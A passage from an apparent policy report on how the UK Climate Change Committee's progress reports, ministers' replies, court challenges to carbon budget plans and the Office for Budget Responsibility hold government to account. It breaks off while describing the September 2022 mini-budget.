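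In heating, the grades closely follow funding. The CCC rates the plans for heat pumps that households buy with help from the Boiler Upgrade Scheme, a government grant, as credible. It sees significant risks in the plans for other existing homes. It rates the plans for low-income homes as insufficient because the government closed the Energy Company Obligation, a scheme that had paid for about a third of heat pumps in existing homes over three years. Installations in existing homes grew by 7% in 2025, compared with 56% the year before. A minister who replied with the total number of heat pumps would not have answered the criticism about poorer households.

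The grades can also show weaknesses in a plan that meets its target according to the government's figures. Those figures show enough cuts to meet the Sixth Carbon Budget, which covers 2033 to 2037. But 17% of the cuts between 2031 and 2037 would come from engineered removals (technology that takes carbon dioxide out of the air), and the CCC found little detail on how these would happen. It judged that credible plans, or plans with only some risks, covered about three-fifths of the cuts required for that budget.

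The grades are still a matter of judgement, and two experts could reasonably disagree about whether a farming policy needs "some adjustment" or "further work". Moving one large policy to the next grade would change the headline figures. The CCC based its 2026 grades on the new government plan for the first time, and warned in an endnote against comparing the percentages with those for 2025. Its estimate in tonnes is a better guide to the change between years. Policies in the top two grades would now cut emissions by about 11 million tonnes more than the CCC had expected a year earlier.

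All this is possible because tonnes of greenhouse gas are a common unit, which lets the CCC add the emissions saved by restoring a peat bog to those saved by an electric lorry. Pandemic preparedness has no equivalent unit.

### What ministers must say in reply

Section 37 (*Response to Committee's reports on progress*) requires the minister to consult the devolved governments on a draft before answering the progress report. The minister can extend the 15 October deadline by order, but either House can block the order. The UK Government's *Government response to the Climate Change Committee* (2025), which replies to the 2025 report, is dated 29 October.

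The government's reply to the CCC must address "the points raised" but need not give reasons. In 2026, for example, the CCC asked for a comprehensive programme to replace fossil fuel heating in public buildings, because the government had announced that it would close the main fund for that work. A minister could probably meet the duty to reply by listing other heating policies and promising to keep the matter under review.

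The duty to give reasons therefore applies about once every five years, when ministers set an emissions limit for a period that begins more than a decade later. The decisions that determine whether the UK stays within that limit, such as whether to keep a heating grant, come up every year, and ministers only have to respond to the committee's advice on them.

The CCC partly makes up for this by tracking its own advice. Each priority recommendation has a code that includes a year, so a reader of the 2026 report can see, for example, that R2025-130, a recommendation that Northern Ireland stop developers fitting fossil fuel boilers in new homes, is a year old. No law obliges ministers to explain why an old recommendation is still on the list, but the code makes it easy for others to ask them.

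### Who uses the findings

MPs can use a progress report most directly, because they can question both the CCC and ministers about it. On 9 September 2026, five weeks before the government's reply was due, the Environmental Audit Committee called in the CCC's chief executive, Emma Pinchbeck, and its acting director for net zero, Eoin Devane. The committee's notice for the meeting, *Progress on climate change mitigation* (2026), listed heat pumps, flights and a possible weakening of targets for electric car sales among the likely topics. MPs were also expected to ask what the CCC wanted to tell the new Prime Minister, who had taken office since June. The change of Prime Minister did not alter the report or the deadline for the government's reply.

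The press brings the CCC's findings to a wider audience. Carbon Brief's *CCC* (2026) and BusinessGreen's *The CCC's annual climate progress report for the UK* (2026) both appeared about a minute after midnight on the day the CCC laid its report before Parliament, so journalists had almost certainly received advance copies. Carbon Brief's headline was about saving people money rather than missed targets. The CCC had encouraged that emphasis by calculating that a typical household with a gas boiler and a petrol car could save about £1,210 a year by switching to a heat pump, an electric car, solar panels and a flexible electricity tariff. An adviser that hopes to embarrass ministers needs voters to notice its findings, and more voters are likely to notice findings about their own bills than about a shortfall in emissions cuts.

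BusinessGreen's article collected reactions to the committee's report from politicians, companies, trade associations, scientists and environmental groups. Campaigners can quote a poor grade without having to prove it themselves, and some have taken ministers to court over their climate plans. Business groups also use the report to press for action. In Aldersgate Group's *Reaction* (2026), the director of the group, an alliance that campaigns for a greener economy, said the UK was at "a critical moment" and cited the report in calling for decisive government action on cheaper electricity.

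The grades could give investors more specific information, because they separate policies that have funding and a timetable from those that are little more than an ambition. A manufacturer choosing between a gas and an electric furnace, for example, would learn that the government has no adequate plan for much of industrial electrification. But the Aldersgate statement is evidence of lobbying and does not show that anyone has moved money because of a grade.

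The CCC's influence on officials is the hardest to observe because most of their work is private. They at least have to read the report, since they must draft the government's response and consult Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland about it. An energy department official trying to save a grant scheme can also tell the Treasury what the CCC is likely to say publicly if the scheme closes.

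## How have ministers answered the Committee's progress reports?

Ministers have answered the CCC's progress reports for well over a decade, and researchers have used their replies to measure the effects of a duty to respond on its own.

*The policy impact of climate change advisory bodies* (Dudley, Holmes and colleagues, 2026) matched the CCC's recommendations from 2009 to 2020 with the government's replies. It coded each reply as accepting, rejecting or non-committal, then tested which features of a recommendation were associated with each kind of reply. The lead author's doctoral thesis, *The UK Climate Change Committee, 2009 to 2020* (Dudley, 2023), gives the detailed counts and adds 36 interviews, mainly with CCC staff and government officials.

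### What the replies contained

The CCC made 700 recommendations in those years, 511 on mitigation (cutting emissions) and 189 on adaptation (preparing for the effects of climate change). The study covers the replies to 592 of them. Of the other 108, 27 were word-for-word repeats in the 2020 report and 81 concerned adaptation, on which the government first had to respond in 2015, so ministers did not necessarily ignore them.

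| Reply | Mitigation | Adaptation | Total | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full acceptance | 5 | 7 | 12 | 2% |
| Partial acceptance | 100 | 22 | 122 | 21% |
| Non-committal | 153 | 26 | 179 | 30% |
| Partial rejection | 209 | 48 | 257 | 43% |
| Full rejection | 17 | 5 | 22 | 4% |
| All replies | 484 | 108 | 592 | 100% |

Ministers accepted, at least in part, 23% of the recommendations they answered. They rejected 47% of those on mitigation and 49% of those on adaptation. Non-committal answers made up 24% of replies on adaptation and 31% of those on mitigation. The 31% figure comes from the published summary, but 153 out of 484 is closer to 32%.

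Summaries of the research differ on what the 2% is a share of. CAST's *When do policymakers accept and reject policy recommendations?* (2025), a briefing from a climate research centre, describes it as a share of the accepted recommendations, as does one sentence of the journal article's abstract. The Tyndall Centre's *How to boost the policy impact of climate advisory bodies* reports that ministers accepted 23% "and only 2% in full", which implies a share of all the replies. The thesis counts show that the second version is right. Ministers fully accepted 12 recommendations, which is 2% of all 592 but 9% of the 134 they accepted.

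Outright rejections were almost as rare as full acceptances. Nearly two-thirds of the replies were partial acceptances or partial rejections, so the results depend heavily on how these were coded. A partial acceptance might endorse the general idea but not the details, or accept half of a recommendation and ignore the other half. A partial rejection might reject half and ignore the other half, claim existing policy already dealt with the problem, or describe policies barely related to it.

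In 2019, for example, the CCC asked for contingency plans in case low-carbon power projects were delayed or cancelled. The government's page-long reply described existing schemes for bringing in new capacity and reported a construction milestone at the Hinkley Point C nuclear plant. Dudley coded this as a partial rejection that dodged the question. That seems fair for the milestone, which was irrelevant to what would happen if such a project failed. But one of the schemes, the Capacity Market, does help to secure replacement supply, and another coder might have given the government some credit for it.

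### How the government reached 85%

In 2023 the government claimed to be "partly or fully acting" on 85% of the CCC's priority recommendations. In *Government response to the Climate Change Committee’s 2024 progress report to Parliament*, Miliband (2024) told the chair of a Lords committee that the new government was "acting or partially acting" on all 35 recommendations addressed to it.

The 23% figure does not disprove either claim, because the study stops in 2020 and the 85% covers only priority recommendations. The larger difference is that the study measured whether ministers had agreed to do what the CCC recommended, while ministers counted whether they were doing something about it. A reply that lists existing policies can easily count as partial rejection in the study and partial action in the ministers' figures.

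On the table's figures, counting every reply short of a full rejection as at least partial action would raise the government's score for 2009 to 2020 from 23% to 96% (570 out of 592). This would not require anyone to invent a policy or misreport a reply. Most of the increase would come from the 257 partial rejections, and the rest from the non-committal replies.

The stricter count is harder to inflate, but it can be unfair to ministers. If they reply that existing policy already covers a recommendation, the reply counts against them even when it is true. An Act creating a new adviser could reduce the problem by requiring ministers to mark each recommendation as accepted or rejected, as the government promised to do for the NIC. The Act would also need a rule for partial acceptance, or ministers would probably mark most recommendations as partially accepted.

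### Which recommendations did ministers accept?

Dudley and colleagues used logistic regression, which estimates how each feature of a recommendation changes the odds of a particular reply when the other features stay the same. Mitigation advice that covered several sectors of the economy had the highest odds of acceptance, which the thesis puts at 4.43 times those of advice about a single sector. The abstract describes such advice as "over four-times more likely" to succeed, which overstates the result because odds are not probabilities. If single-sector advice had a 20% chance of acceptance, multiplying the odds by 4.43 would raise the chance to about 53%, which is less than three times as high.

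A target or deadline in a recommendation cut the odds that ministers would accept it by more than half, and so did a focus on buildings. Ministers were also more likely to reject mitigation advice about waste or, as CAST reports, advice addressed to a department without statutory responsibility for climate change.

The pattern differed for adaptation, where repeated recommendations had 4.46 times the odds of acceptance. Ministers rejected advice on flood risk more often, and advice that supported existing policy less often. These estimates come from only 108 recommendations, and some other estimates in the same models are too imprecise to use. CAST's briefing advises all climate advisers to repeat their recommendations, but the mitigation regression showed no significant benefit from repetition. Together, the recorded features explained only a modest part of the variation in ministers' replies.

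Officials told Dudley that advice covering several sectors was easier to accept because it constrained the government less. Departments also had to agree each reply collectively, and none could object to a recommendation that was already government policy. Advisers should therefore be wary of measuring their success by acceptance. The CCC could probably have raised its acceptance rate by leaving out numbers and dates, but that would have made it much harder to tell whether ministers had done what they accepted.

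The share of the CCC's mitigation recommendations that ministers accepted fell from 43% between 2009 and 2011 to 18% between 2012 and 2020. In 2019 they accepted one out of 48. A founding member of the CCC remembered a "honeymoon period" that ended after the committee's advice on the Fourth Carbon Budget in 2011. The CCC had also moved on from energy to harder subjects such as buildings.

But the average number of recommendations the CCC made also rose, from about 22 a year in the first period to 46 in the second, while the number accepted fell only from about ten a year to eight. Dudley, Jordan and Lorenzoni (2022), in *Advising national climate policy makers*, also found that the CCC became more willing to challenge existing policy. The falling rate is therefore weak evidence that ministers were listening less. They may have been able to take on a fairly steady number of new commitments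 each year, however many the CCC recommended.

### A written answer is not an outcome

Dudley and colleagues use written acceptance as a proxy for policy impact and leave the question of how much accepted advice the government carried out to later research. Ministers may accept advice and not act on it, or reject advice and later adopt it.

Between 2011 and 2020 the CCC's adaptation committee recommended action on overheating in buildings at least ten times, and each time the government rejected the advice or avoided committing to it. In 2021 ministers published a heat and buildings strategy that included a plan to reduce the risk. Dudley's interviewees partly credited heatwaves, reports of deaths and stronger scientific evidence. Because the committee had kept repeating its advice, the proposal was still available when ministers wanted it. One interviewee warned that the pressure from extreme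 weather lasts only "for a month or so". That would be a serious problem for an adviser on events that may not happen for decades.

Officials also complained that three months was too short to work out the consequences of a new recommendation, so at first they often advised against it or put off a decision. By the time the CCC repeated it, they had had longer to consider it, and sometimes there was a new minister. A tight deadline for replies may therefore lead ministers to reject some sound recommendations.

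In a more recent example, the UK Government told the CCC in October 2025 that it would consider the advice to set the Seventh Carbon Budget at 535 million tonnes and respond "in due course". The study would have coded that reply as non-committal, yet seven months later Miliband proposed that figure. One official told Dudley that agreeing to an overall target was much easier than agreeing to specific policies.

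Ministers can also reopen decisions after accepting the advice behind them. In 2019 and 2020 the CCC recommended bringing the ban on new petrol and diesel vehicles forward to the early 2030s. The government accepted, partly because the car industry was fairly supportive. By November 2026 a later government was considering whether to loosen the rules that make manufacturers sell more electric cars.

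### A reasoned refusal and an evasive answer

The 2025 response contains two replies of very different quality. The CCC had asked for a policy to make the aviation industry responsible for getting its emissions to net zero by 2050. The UK Government refused to include limits on demand for flights. It cited evidence that new fuels, new technologies and carbon pricing could achieve net zero without them, and named the policies it was relying on, including a mandate for sustainable fuel and an emissions trading scheme that covers domestic flights and flights to most of Europe.

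That argument may be wrong, and the reply mostly asserts the evidence rather than explaining it. But critics know what the government has ruled out and what would have to go right for its approach to work. They can return to demand if sustainable fuel proves scarce or expensive. MPs on the Environmental Audit Committee planned to ask the CCC in September 2026 how likely such limits were. A week after that meeting, the CCC warned publicly that the government could not expand Heathrow airport unless it required airlines and airports to deal with their emissions.

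The government's reply on public buildings is evasive. The CCC had recommended a comprehensive programme to decarbonise them. The government answered that it was helping to pay for solar panels on about 250 schools, 260 NHS sites and 15 military sites, and that existing grants for low-carbon work would continue until 2027/28. It added that it was "continuing to consider" how best to support the public sector. Solar panels can save a hospital money, but they do not replace its gas boiler. The government neither promised a programme to follow the grants nor explained why there should not be one.

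The reply on public buildings does not make the ministers' position clear, so anyone who wanted to challenge it would first have to establish what that position was. The CCC repeated its request in 2026. The replies on public buildings and aviation probably both satisfy the duty to respond. A duty to comply or explain would have made little difference to the aviation reply, which already gives a reason, but it would have required ministers to make a decision on public buildings.

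### Three extensions in a row

Ministers used their power to extend the 15 October deadline in 2023, 2024 and 2025.

| Progress report | Extension | Response | Time after 15 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | To 31 October 2023 | Due by the extended date | Up to 16 days |
| 2024 | To 19 December 2024 | 17 December 2024 | 63 days |
| 2025 | Extended by order | 29 October 2025 | 14 days |
| 2026 | No order traced by early December | None traced by early December | Not established |

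The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Response to the Committee on Climate Change Report* (2023) justifies the extension on the grounds that the government needed enough time to lay its response before Parliament. The longest extension came in 2024, after a new government took office in July. NQA's *The Response to the Committee on Climate Change Report (Extension of Period)* (2024), a notice from a certification company, gives the new deadline as 19 December, so the reply arrived two days early. In 2025 the government published its response on the same day as its new plan for meeting the carbon budgets, so the response could refer to policies in the plan.

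These delays were lawful and did little obvious harm, since a late answer that describes a real plan is more useful than a punctual one that only promises a plan. But three extensions in a row make the 15 October deadline look negotiable. Parliament blocked none of them. According to UK Parliament's *Response to the Committee on Climate Change Report (Extension of Period) Order* (2025), the committee that checks the legal quality of such orders drew the 2025 one to the attention of both Houses, but only on 22 October, a week after the original deadline.

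There is no traceable response to the June 2026 report or extension of the deadline, but this does not prove that ministers missed the deadline. The Act sets no penalty for missing it.

### The letter on electric cars

An annual report may come too late to influence a decision ministers are about to make. On 18 November 2026 the CCC published a letter from its chair, Nigel Topping, to the transport secretary, Heidi Alexander, who was reviewing the Zero Emission Vehicle Mandate. The mandate requires manufacturers to increase the share of electric vehicles in their UK sales each year.

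Weakening the electric vehicle mandate would probably cause the UK to miss its legal climate targets, according to *Dual risk to climate targets and cost of living* (2026), a Climate Change Committee (CCC) summary that accompanied the letter. Electric vehicles provide the largest share of emissions cuts in the government's own plan up to 2037. In June the CCC had listed them among the policies with credible plans, so a weaker mandate would damage one of the strongest parts of the government's plan.

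The CCC also argued against the change using the government's published impact assessment, which implied that lower sales targets would increase fuel use by 15 million barrels of oil a year by 2030. The CCC estimated that importing this oil would cost over £1 billion a year at current prices. It said a typical household could save around £800 a year by switching to an electric car, and reminded ministers that the carbon budgets of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland depend on the mandate.

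The CCC could send this letter quickly because it already had the analysis, staff and standing to comment on a live decision. It wrote to Alexander, the minister in charge of the review, although the transport department does not normally answer its progress reports. The duty to respond covers those reports but not letters like this one, so she had no statutory deadline for a reply. If she weakened the mandate, however, she would do so after the CCC had publicly warned about the effect on targets that Parliament had made law.

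## Can courts make ministers deliver?

Ministers may lawfully reject the CCC's advice, so campaigners who go to court have to show that a minister has breached a specific duty. The most useful duties in the Climate Change Act concern the government's own plans for meeting carbon budgets. Campaigners won High Court challenges to those plans in 2022 and 2024. Both times the judge ruled on how ministers had prepared the plan and left its merits to Parliament.

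### Why the claims are about plans

In *Friends of the Earth v Secretary of State for Business, Energy* (2022), Mr Justice Holgate repeated an earlier court's statement that judges are "not responsible for making political, social, or economic choices". Judges can decide what the Act means and whether the minister considered everything it required. They can also find a decision irrational, but showing that a decision is irrational is much harder than showing it is unwise. The court does not decide whether the government should have backed insulation rather than hydrogen.

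Section 4 of the Act requires the minister to keep emissions within each carbon budget. But the official figures for the Sixth Carbon Budget (2033 to 2037) are not due until May 2039, too late for a ruling to prevent the emissions. Campaigners have therefore relied on the duties in sections 13 and 14 to prepare policies that the minister "considers will enable" the budgets to be met, and to report them to Parliament.

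The CCC's advice has less legal force when ministers prepare policies than when they set a budget. In 2023, in a case brought by the campaign group Global Feedback about diet and climate change, the Court of Appeal held that a minister preparing policies under section 13 had no duty to take the CCC's advice into account, let alone to follow it unless there were cogent reasons not to. The judges thought it "telling" that Parliament had not imposed such a duty, according to Mr Justice Sheldon's judgment in *Friends of the Earth v Secretary of State for Energy Security* (2024), the second of the successful cases.

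Another group, Plan B Earth, had already tried to base a claim largely on the CCC's criticisms. Mr Justice Bourne refused it permission to proceed in 2021. He reasoned that Parliament had created the CCC to criticise the government, so its criticism showed that the Act was working and not that ministers had broken it. Mr Justice Chamberlain quoted this reasoning in *Friends of the Earth v Secretary of State for Environment, Food* (2024).

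### The missing 5%

The government published its Net Zero Strategy on 19 October 2021 as its plan for meeting the carbon budgets up to 2037. Friends of the Earth, the environmental law charity ClientEarth and the campaign group Good Law Project all challenged it.

The minister had been in the job for a month when he approved the strategy. Officials sent him their advice on a Friday evening and asked for an answer by 10 a.m. on Monday, and he agreed on the Sunday. They told him that the policies whose effects they could estimate would achieve about 95% of the cuts required for the Sixth Carbon Budget, if "delivered in full". On those figures, the UK would emit 202 million tonnes a year, when the budget allowed 193 million.

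A 42-page annex listed the policies and marked which had estimates, but left out the estimates, although officials had them. For the remaining 5% of the cuts, officials referred to "planned policy work" without telling the minister which policies would close the gap, or whether anyone had calculated what those policies might achieve.

Holgate rejected the claimants' most ambitious argument, that the quantified policies had to add up to 100% of the required cuts. He reasoned that forecasts so far ahead always involve judgement, and that a minister may rely partly on policies that nobody can yet quantify. A larger gap would need a more convincing case. But the Act makes the minister, not officials, responsible for that judgement, and without a figure for each policy the minister could not tell whether the strategy depended too heavily on a few uncertain policies.

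The published strategy had the same omissions. The government argued that it only had to set out its policies in its report to Parliament. Holgate held that it also had to explain, with numbers, how those policies would meet the budgets. Parliament and the public could not have learned of the 5% gap from the strategy. The government first revealed it in its written defence to the claims.

Holgate declared that ministers had breached both duties and ordered them to lay a new report before Parliament by the end of March 2023. He did not quash the strategy; the claimants thought much of it commendable and had not asked him to. The government later announced that it would drop its appeal, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *R (oao Friends of the Earth) v. Secretary of State for Business*.

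### "Delivered in full"

The replacement, the Carbon Budget Delivery Plan of March 2023, estimated the emissions cuts from 191 policies and listed another 143 without estimates. The estimated cuts now came to 97% of those required for the Sixth Carbon Budget. The same three groups sued again, this time over the risk that the policies would not work as planned.

Officials knew that the risk was substantial. In November 2022 they had shown Grant Shapps, soon to become energy secretary, a chart rating their confidence in the planned savings. They had medium confidence or better in only just over half of the savings required for the Sixth Carbon Budget. The environment department warned that its own figures generally represented "maximum feasible savings rather than a likely scenario".

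Before Shapps approved the plan in March, officials gave him a written description of the risks to each policy instead of the ratings, which they considered too crude for an experienced minister. They also told him that the 97% figure depended on the package "being delivered in full", and that it was reasonable to expect this.

The government's lawyers said this sentence only described how officials had added up the savings, since some policies would do better than expected and others worse. Sheldon disagreed and found that Shapps would have understood it to mean that every policy would deliver all its savings, which the government accepted was untrue. A decision based on that assumption was irrational because the evidence did not support it.

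Sheldon added that the decision would have been unlawful even if Shapps had not made the assumption, because Shapps could not tell which policies would fall short, or by how much. One policy encouraged farmers to test slurry before spreading it, and was supposed to save about 960 tonnes of emissions a year. Officials described the delivery risk as "uncertain". Shapps could not know from this whether the policy would miss its figure by a little or a lot, and the same was true of much larger policies. Sheldon suggested that officials could have given him one forecast that assumed lower savings from the weaker policies and another that allowed for some policies to exceed expectations.

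Because of these findings, the claimants won on three of their five grounds: missing information about risk, an unsupported assumption and an irrational conclusion. They won on a fourth because of a narrower point about wording. Under the Act, the policies "must be such as to contribute to sustainable development", but the plan described a positive contribution only as "likely".

The claimants lost the fifth ground, which could have mattered most to outsiders. They wanted the government to publish the risks to each policy, and Sheldon held that section 14 did not require it. A minister must therefore know how likely each policy is to fail, but does not have to include this in the report to Parliament.

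### The CCC as a witness for both sides

Ministers did not have to consider the CCC's advice on their plans, but judges could use it as evidence. In 2020 the CCC had asked for a quantified set of policies, and a week after the Net Zero Strategy appeared it complained that the government had not quantified each policy. Holgate gave both statements considerable weight. Friends of the Earth had also written to the CCC's chief executive before the hearing and received a reply confirming that the missing figures made the risks hard to assess.

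The government also quoted the CCC, which had called the strategy "ambitious and comprehensive" and said it fulfilled the Act's requirement to present policies. Holgate held that interpreting the Act was a matter for the court, not the CCC, and decided that the strategy did not meet the requirement.

In the second case Lord Deben, the CCC's former chair, gave evidence for Friends of the Earth. He said the new plan assumed that everything would go exactly as intended and left no room for delays. He also said its greater detail had made the CCC less confident, because it could no longer give vague proposals the benefit of the doubt. But Sheldon said that without the mistaken assumption, the CCC's analysis and the claimants' similar arguments would not have come close to proving irrationality.

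The CCC's competence even helped the government on the fifth ground. The CCC had assessed the plan in June 2023 without seeing the official risk analysis, and Sheldon took this as a sign that it did not need the analysis to do its job. An adviser that does its job well despite poor information may therefore weaken the legal case for giving it better information.

### The plan of October 2025

Leigh Day (2024), the claimants' solicitors, reported that the government had 12 months from the May 2024 ruling to produce another report. The Carbon Budget and Growth Delivery Plan appeared on 29 October 2025, nearly 18 months after the ruling. Courts can extend such deadlines, so the date alone does not show that ministers disobeyed the order. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2025) counts the plan as the third draft. According to edie's *UK Government hopes to avoid another legal challenge with refreshed net-zero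 strategy*, the government claimed its measures would achieve 96% of the cuts needed by 2030.

We found no judicial review of this plan, although there may have been a claim that attracted little publicity. The usual time limit for a claim is three months, so it is probably too late to challenge the original decision. But the duty to prepare policies continues, so a minister who dropped a large policy without replacing it could still face a new claim.

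A separate human-rights case does not challenge the plan, though it is easily mistaken for one that does. In Good Law Project's *Statement of Facts and Grounds* (February 2026), the claimants rely on a letter they sent to the government on 10 September 2025, seven weeks before the plan came out. The government replied that they were in effect attacking the Climate Change Act itself, long after the deadline for doing so, and that they were not victims of any breach of human rights. The outcome of the case is unclear.

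### A looser duty fails

The Act treats adaptation to climate change differently, setting no target and leaving ministers to choose the objectives. Section 58 requires a programme that sets out those objectives, the government's policies for meeting them and a timetable, and that addresses the risks in the latest official assessment.

Friends of the Earth, Kevin Jordan and Doug Paulley challenged the third National Adaptation Programme, published in July 2023. Jordan lived on the eroding Norfolk coast at Hemsby, and the council demolished his home after a storm in November 2023. Paulley, a wheelchair user in a care home, has health conditions that make extreme heat dangerous for him. The claimants argued that the programme's objectives were legally inadequate and that ministers had not considered whether its policies would work. They also made claims under equality and human rights law.

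The CCC had judged that the programme fell far short of what the growing risks required, according to Chamberlain's *Rex (Friends of the Earth Ltd and others) v Secretary of State* (2025), the law report of the case. The High Court still dismissed the claim in October 2024 (Local Government Lawyer, *High Court dismisses challenge over Government climate change plan*). The barrister Ryan Kohli stressed the margin of appreciation, the latitude courts leave to governments, in *Challenge to Government’s climate change adaptation programme fails* (2024). The claimants applied to the European Court of Human Rights in July 2025.

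The programme's wording gave a judge little to measure. One objective was to "improve the nation's resilience to future flood and coastal erosion risks". Almost any spending on sea walls would count towards it, and no particular amount of erosion would prove that ministers had failed. Ministers had said in an earlier document that they wanted measurable indicators, but section 58 does not mention any.

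### What makes a duty enforceable?

Courts can enforce a minister's duty to the extent that a judge can tell whether the minister has performed it without deciding what good policy would be. Section 13 leaves much to the minister's opinion, but that opinion must be about a number Parliament has approved, so the judge can ask what the minister knew about the number and whether the minister's conclusion followed from it.

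| Duty in the Climate Change Act | What a judge can check | Result in these cases |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare policies to meet carbon budgets (section 13) | Whether the minister had the necessary information and reasoned from it rationally | Breached in 2022 and 2024 |
| Report those policies to Parliament (section 14) | Whether the report explains and quantifies how they will meet the budgets | Breached in 2022, met in 2024 |
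| Publish an adaptation programme (section 58) | Whether it contains objectives, policies and a timetable that address the official list of risks | Claim dismissed in 2024 |
| Respond to the CCC's progress report (section 37) | Whether the response covers the points raised | Not at issue |

Comply or explain would probably be easier to enforce than a duty to respond, because a judge could see whether the minister had departed from a recommendation and published reasons. It is less certain how good those reasons would have to be. In planning law, reasons must be intelligible and adequate, and must deal with the main points in dispute. Sheldon refused to apply that standard to the delivery plan, because a plan does not settle a dispute between two sides. A minister's refusal of a specific recommendation looks more like a planning decision, but these cases do not establish whether a court would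 treat it as one.

Enforcement also needs someone willing to sue. Campaign groups with legal teams brought most of these cases, and the CCC brought none. Even a claimant who proves a breach may get no remedy, because a court must normally refuse one if the outcome would very probably have been much the same without the error.

### Better paperwork or better policy?

One criticism is that the campaigners won two new documents and no cuts in emissions. Neither judge ordered the government to insulate homes or close power stations, and Shapps could perhaps have approved the same policies lawfully with a better briefing. A lawful plan can also be weak. The CCC gave some of the current plan's policies poor grades in June 2026, although no court is known to have found that plan unlawful. The judgments do not show that litigation has reduced emissions, and the change of government in July 2024 makes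 any effect of the litigation hard to isolate.

Another objection is that litigation moves policy from elected ministers to the courts. The judgments give it limited support. Holgate let ministers rely on policies they could not quantify, and Sheldon said that Parliament, with the CCC's help, was the proper place to scrutinise the plan. But fear of the courts affected how officials worked. While preparing the 2023 plan, they asked departments to favour policies with estimates because relying more on unquantified policies carried "increased legal risk", even though policies that are easy to measure are not necessarily better.

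The best reply to both objections is that the cases forced the government to disclose information it had kept private. The first case exposed the 5% gap. According to Holder's *'A big win for climate transparency'*, the government's assessments of the risks to its policies became public for the first time during the second. ClientEarth claims that litigation has produced "better information for Parliament and the public". Deben's evidence supports this, since the fuller plan that followed the first ruling let the CCC judge it more severely.

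That benefit may not last, because the court case, rather than any duty to publish, made the risk assessments public. ClientEarth was still asking for more openness about the risks to individual policies after the 2025 plan appeared. Officials argued in the 2024 case that their colleagues would write more guarded assessments if they expected them to be published. The worry is reasonable, but the government's preferred solution left outsiders with only a summary for each sector of the economy.

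### Could a court enforce a duty to be "prepared"?

Suppose an Act required ministers to ensure that the UK was prepared for a severe pandemic. Enforcing it would mean deciding how many hospital beds, masks and laboratories were enough, and a judge would almost certainly leave that decision to ministers. The duty would resemble section 58. A court could check that a plan existed and covered the risks on an official list, but nobody would know whether the country was prepared until a pandemic happened.

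A duty modelled on section 13 would give the court a clearer standard to apply. Parliament could approve a specific requirement, such as the number of people the health service must be able to test each day within a month of an outbreak. The minister would then have to prepare policies that he or she considered sufficient to meet it. If officials knew that a laboratory contract had lapsed and did not tell the minister, a court could find the plan unlawful before anyone fell ill. The requirement could still be too low, and officials might neglect anything it did not cover.

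Human rights law might eventually provide another route. In an April 2024 case against Switzerland, described by Chamberlain, the European Court of Human Rights held that states must adopt measures against the worst effects of climate change and apply them in practice. But it found Switzerland in breach over its efforts to cut emissions, citing a missed target and the lack of a carbon budget, and did not examine adaptation. It also left states wide latitude in how they meet their obligations.

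Even a carefully drafted duty might not have corrected the UK's focus on influenza before Covid-19. Choosing which disease to plan for means making a prediction based on expert advice, and Sheldon said courts should be slow to interfere with such judgements. A minister who had received a full and accurate briefing on an influenza pandemic would probably have won in court.

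## How did the Office for Budget Responsibility gain influence, and what happened when it was bypassed?

The OBR's influence depends far more on the investors who buy government bonds, known as gilts, than on the courts, which have played almost no part. These investors want a forecast that ministers did not write. The Treasury produced the official forecasts until 2010, when the chancellor, George Osborne, set up the OBR. In the 2015 version of its Charter for Budget Responsibility, the Treasury acknowledged "past weaknesses in the credibility" of economic and fiscal forecasting.

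### A forecast that the chancellor has to use

A three-member Budget Responsibility Committee runs the OBR, which publishes a five-year forecast of the economy and the public finances twice a year. Once a year, the OBR judges whether the government is likely to meet its fiscal rules, the limits on borrowing and debt that ministers set for themselves. The main current rules require revenue to cover day-to-day spending in 2029–30 and net financial debt to be falling as a share of the economy by then.

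Many countries have an institution similar to the Office for Budget Responsibility, but the Treasury Committee's *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026) names only two others, in Belgium and the Netherlands, that produce their government's official forecasts. Many of the rest publish alternative forecasts, which a finance minister can more easily ignore because the budget uses different figures.

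In the current Charter, HM Treasury states that the government has adopted the OBR's forecasts as the official ones for the Budget. A chancellor who disagrees with them must explain why to Parliament, but the Charter sets no deadline for the explanation and no standard for its quality. No chancellor is known to have formally disagreed, probably because they would have to ask MPs and lenders to believe a more convenient figure from the Treasury.

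The OBR also checks the government's estimate of what each policy would cost, and states whether it agrees, disagrees or had too little time or information to judge. A chancellor who adds a tax cut the night before a Budget risks a public note that nobody outside the government has verified the cost. The OBR may say that a tax cut would cost £10 billion, but not that hospitals need the money more.

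The OBR makes no recommendations, but it affects what chancellors do because its forecast determines their headroom, the margin by which they are on course to meet the fiscal rules. At the October 2026 Budget, the OBR put headroom in 2029–30 at £15 billion, after conflict in the Middle East had reduced it by more than £8 billion, according to Investment Week's *OBR cuts fiscal headroom to £15bn by 2029/30 after Middle East shock* (2026). This left the chancellor, John Healey, with less money to promise.

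A year earlier, the OBR had lowered its forecast for productivity growth, which cut expected tax receipts in 2029–30 by £16 billion. In HM Treasury's *Government Response to the 2025 Fiscal Risks and Sustainability Report* (2025), ministers said they had more than offset the resulting rise in borrowing from that year onwards. A bad forecast makes a chancellor's choices more visible but does not always change them. In the same response, ministers quoted the OBR's observation that governments had generally not tightened policy when forecasts got worse.

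Chancellors can also exploit the forecast. The OBR has to base it on stated government policy, even if nobody expects ministers to carry that policy out. According to the Lords committee report covered by WiredGov, a government can meet the debt rule by promising future action it never takes. A pandemic adviser would have the same problem if it had to count equipment that a department promised to buy in three years' time.

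One part of the Charter closely resembles comply or explain and, as with carbon budgets, the duty depends on a numerical limit. The government sets a cap on welfare spending, and the OBR assesses whether forecast spending exceeds it by more than an agreed margin. If so, the work and pensions secretary must either propose measures to reduce spending or explain to the Commons why the breach is justified. MPs then debate and vote, normally within 28 sitting days.

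### The mini-budget of September 2022

Liz Truss became prime minister on 6 September 2022 and appointed Kwasi Kwarteng as chancellor. That day the OBR sent Kwarteng a draft forecast and offered to update it in time for the new government's first fiscal statement. Kwarteng did not take up the offer. Within days he also dismissed the Treasury's most senior official, Sir Tom Scholar.

On 23 September Kwarteng announced tax cuts worth about £45 billion a year by 2026–27. The plan cancelled a rise in corporation tax, reversed a rise in National Insurance, brought forward a cut in the basic rate of income tax and abolished the 45% top rate. It contained no spending cuts or tax rises large enough to fund these measures. The government also expected to spend about £60 billion over six months to hold down energy bills.

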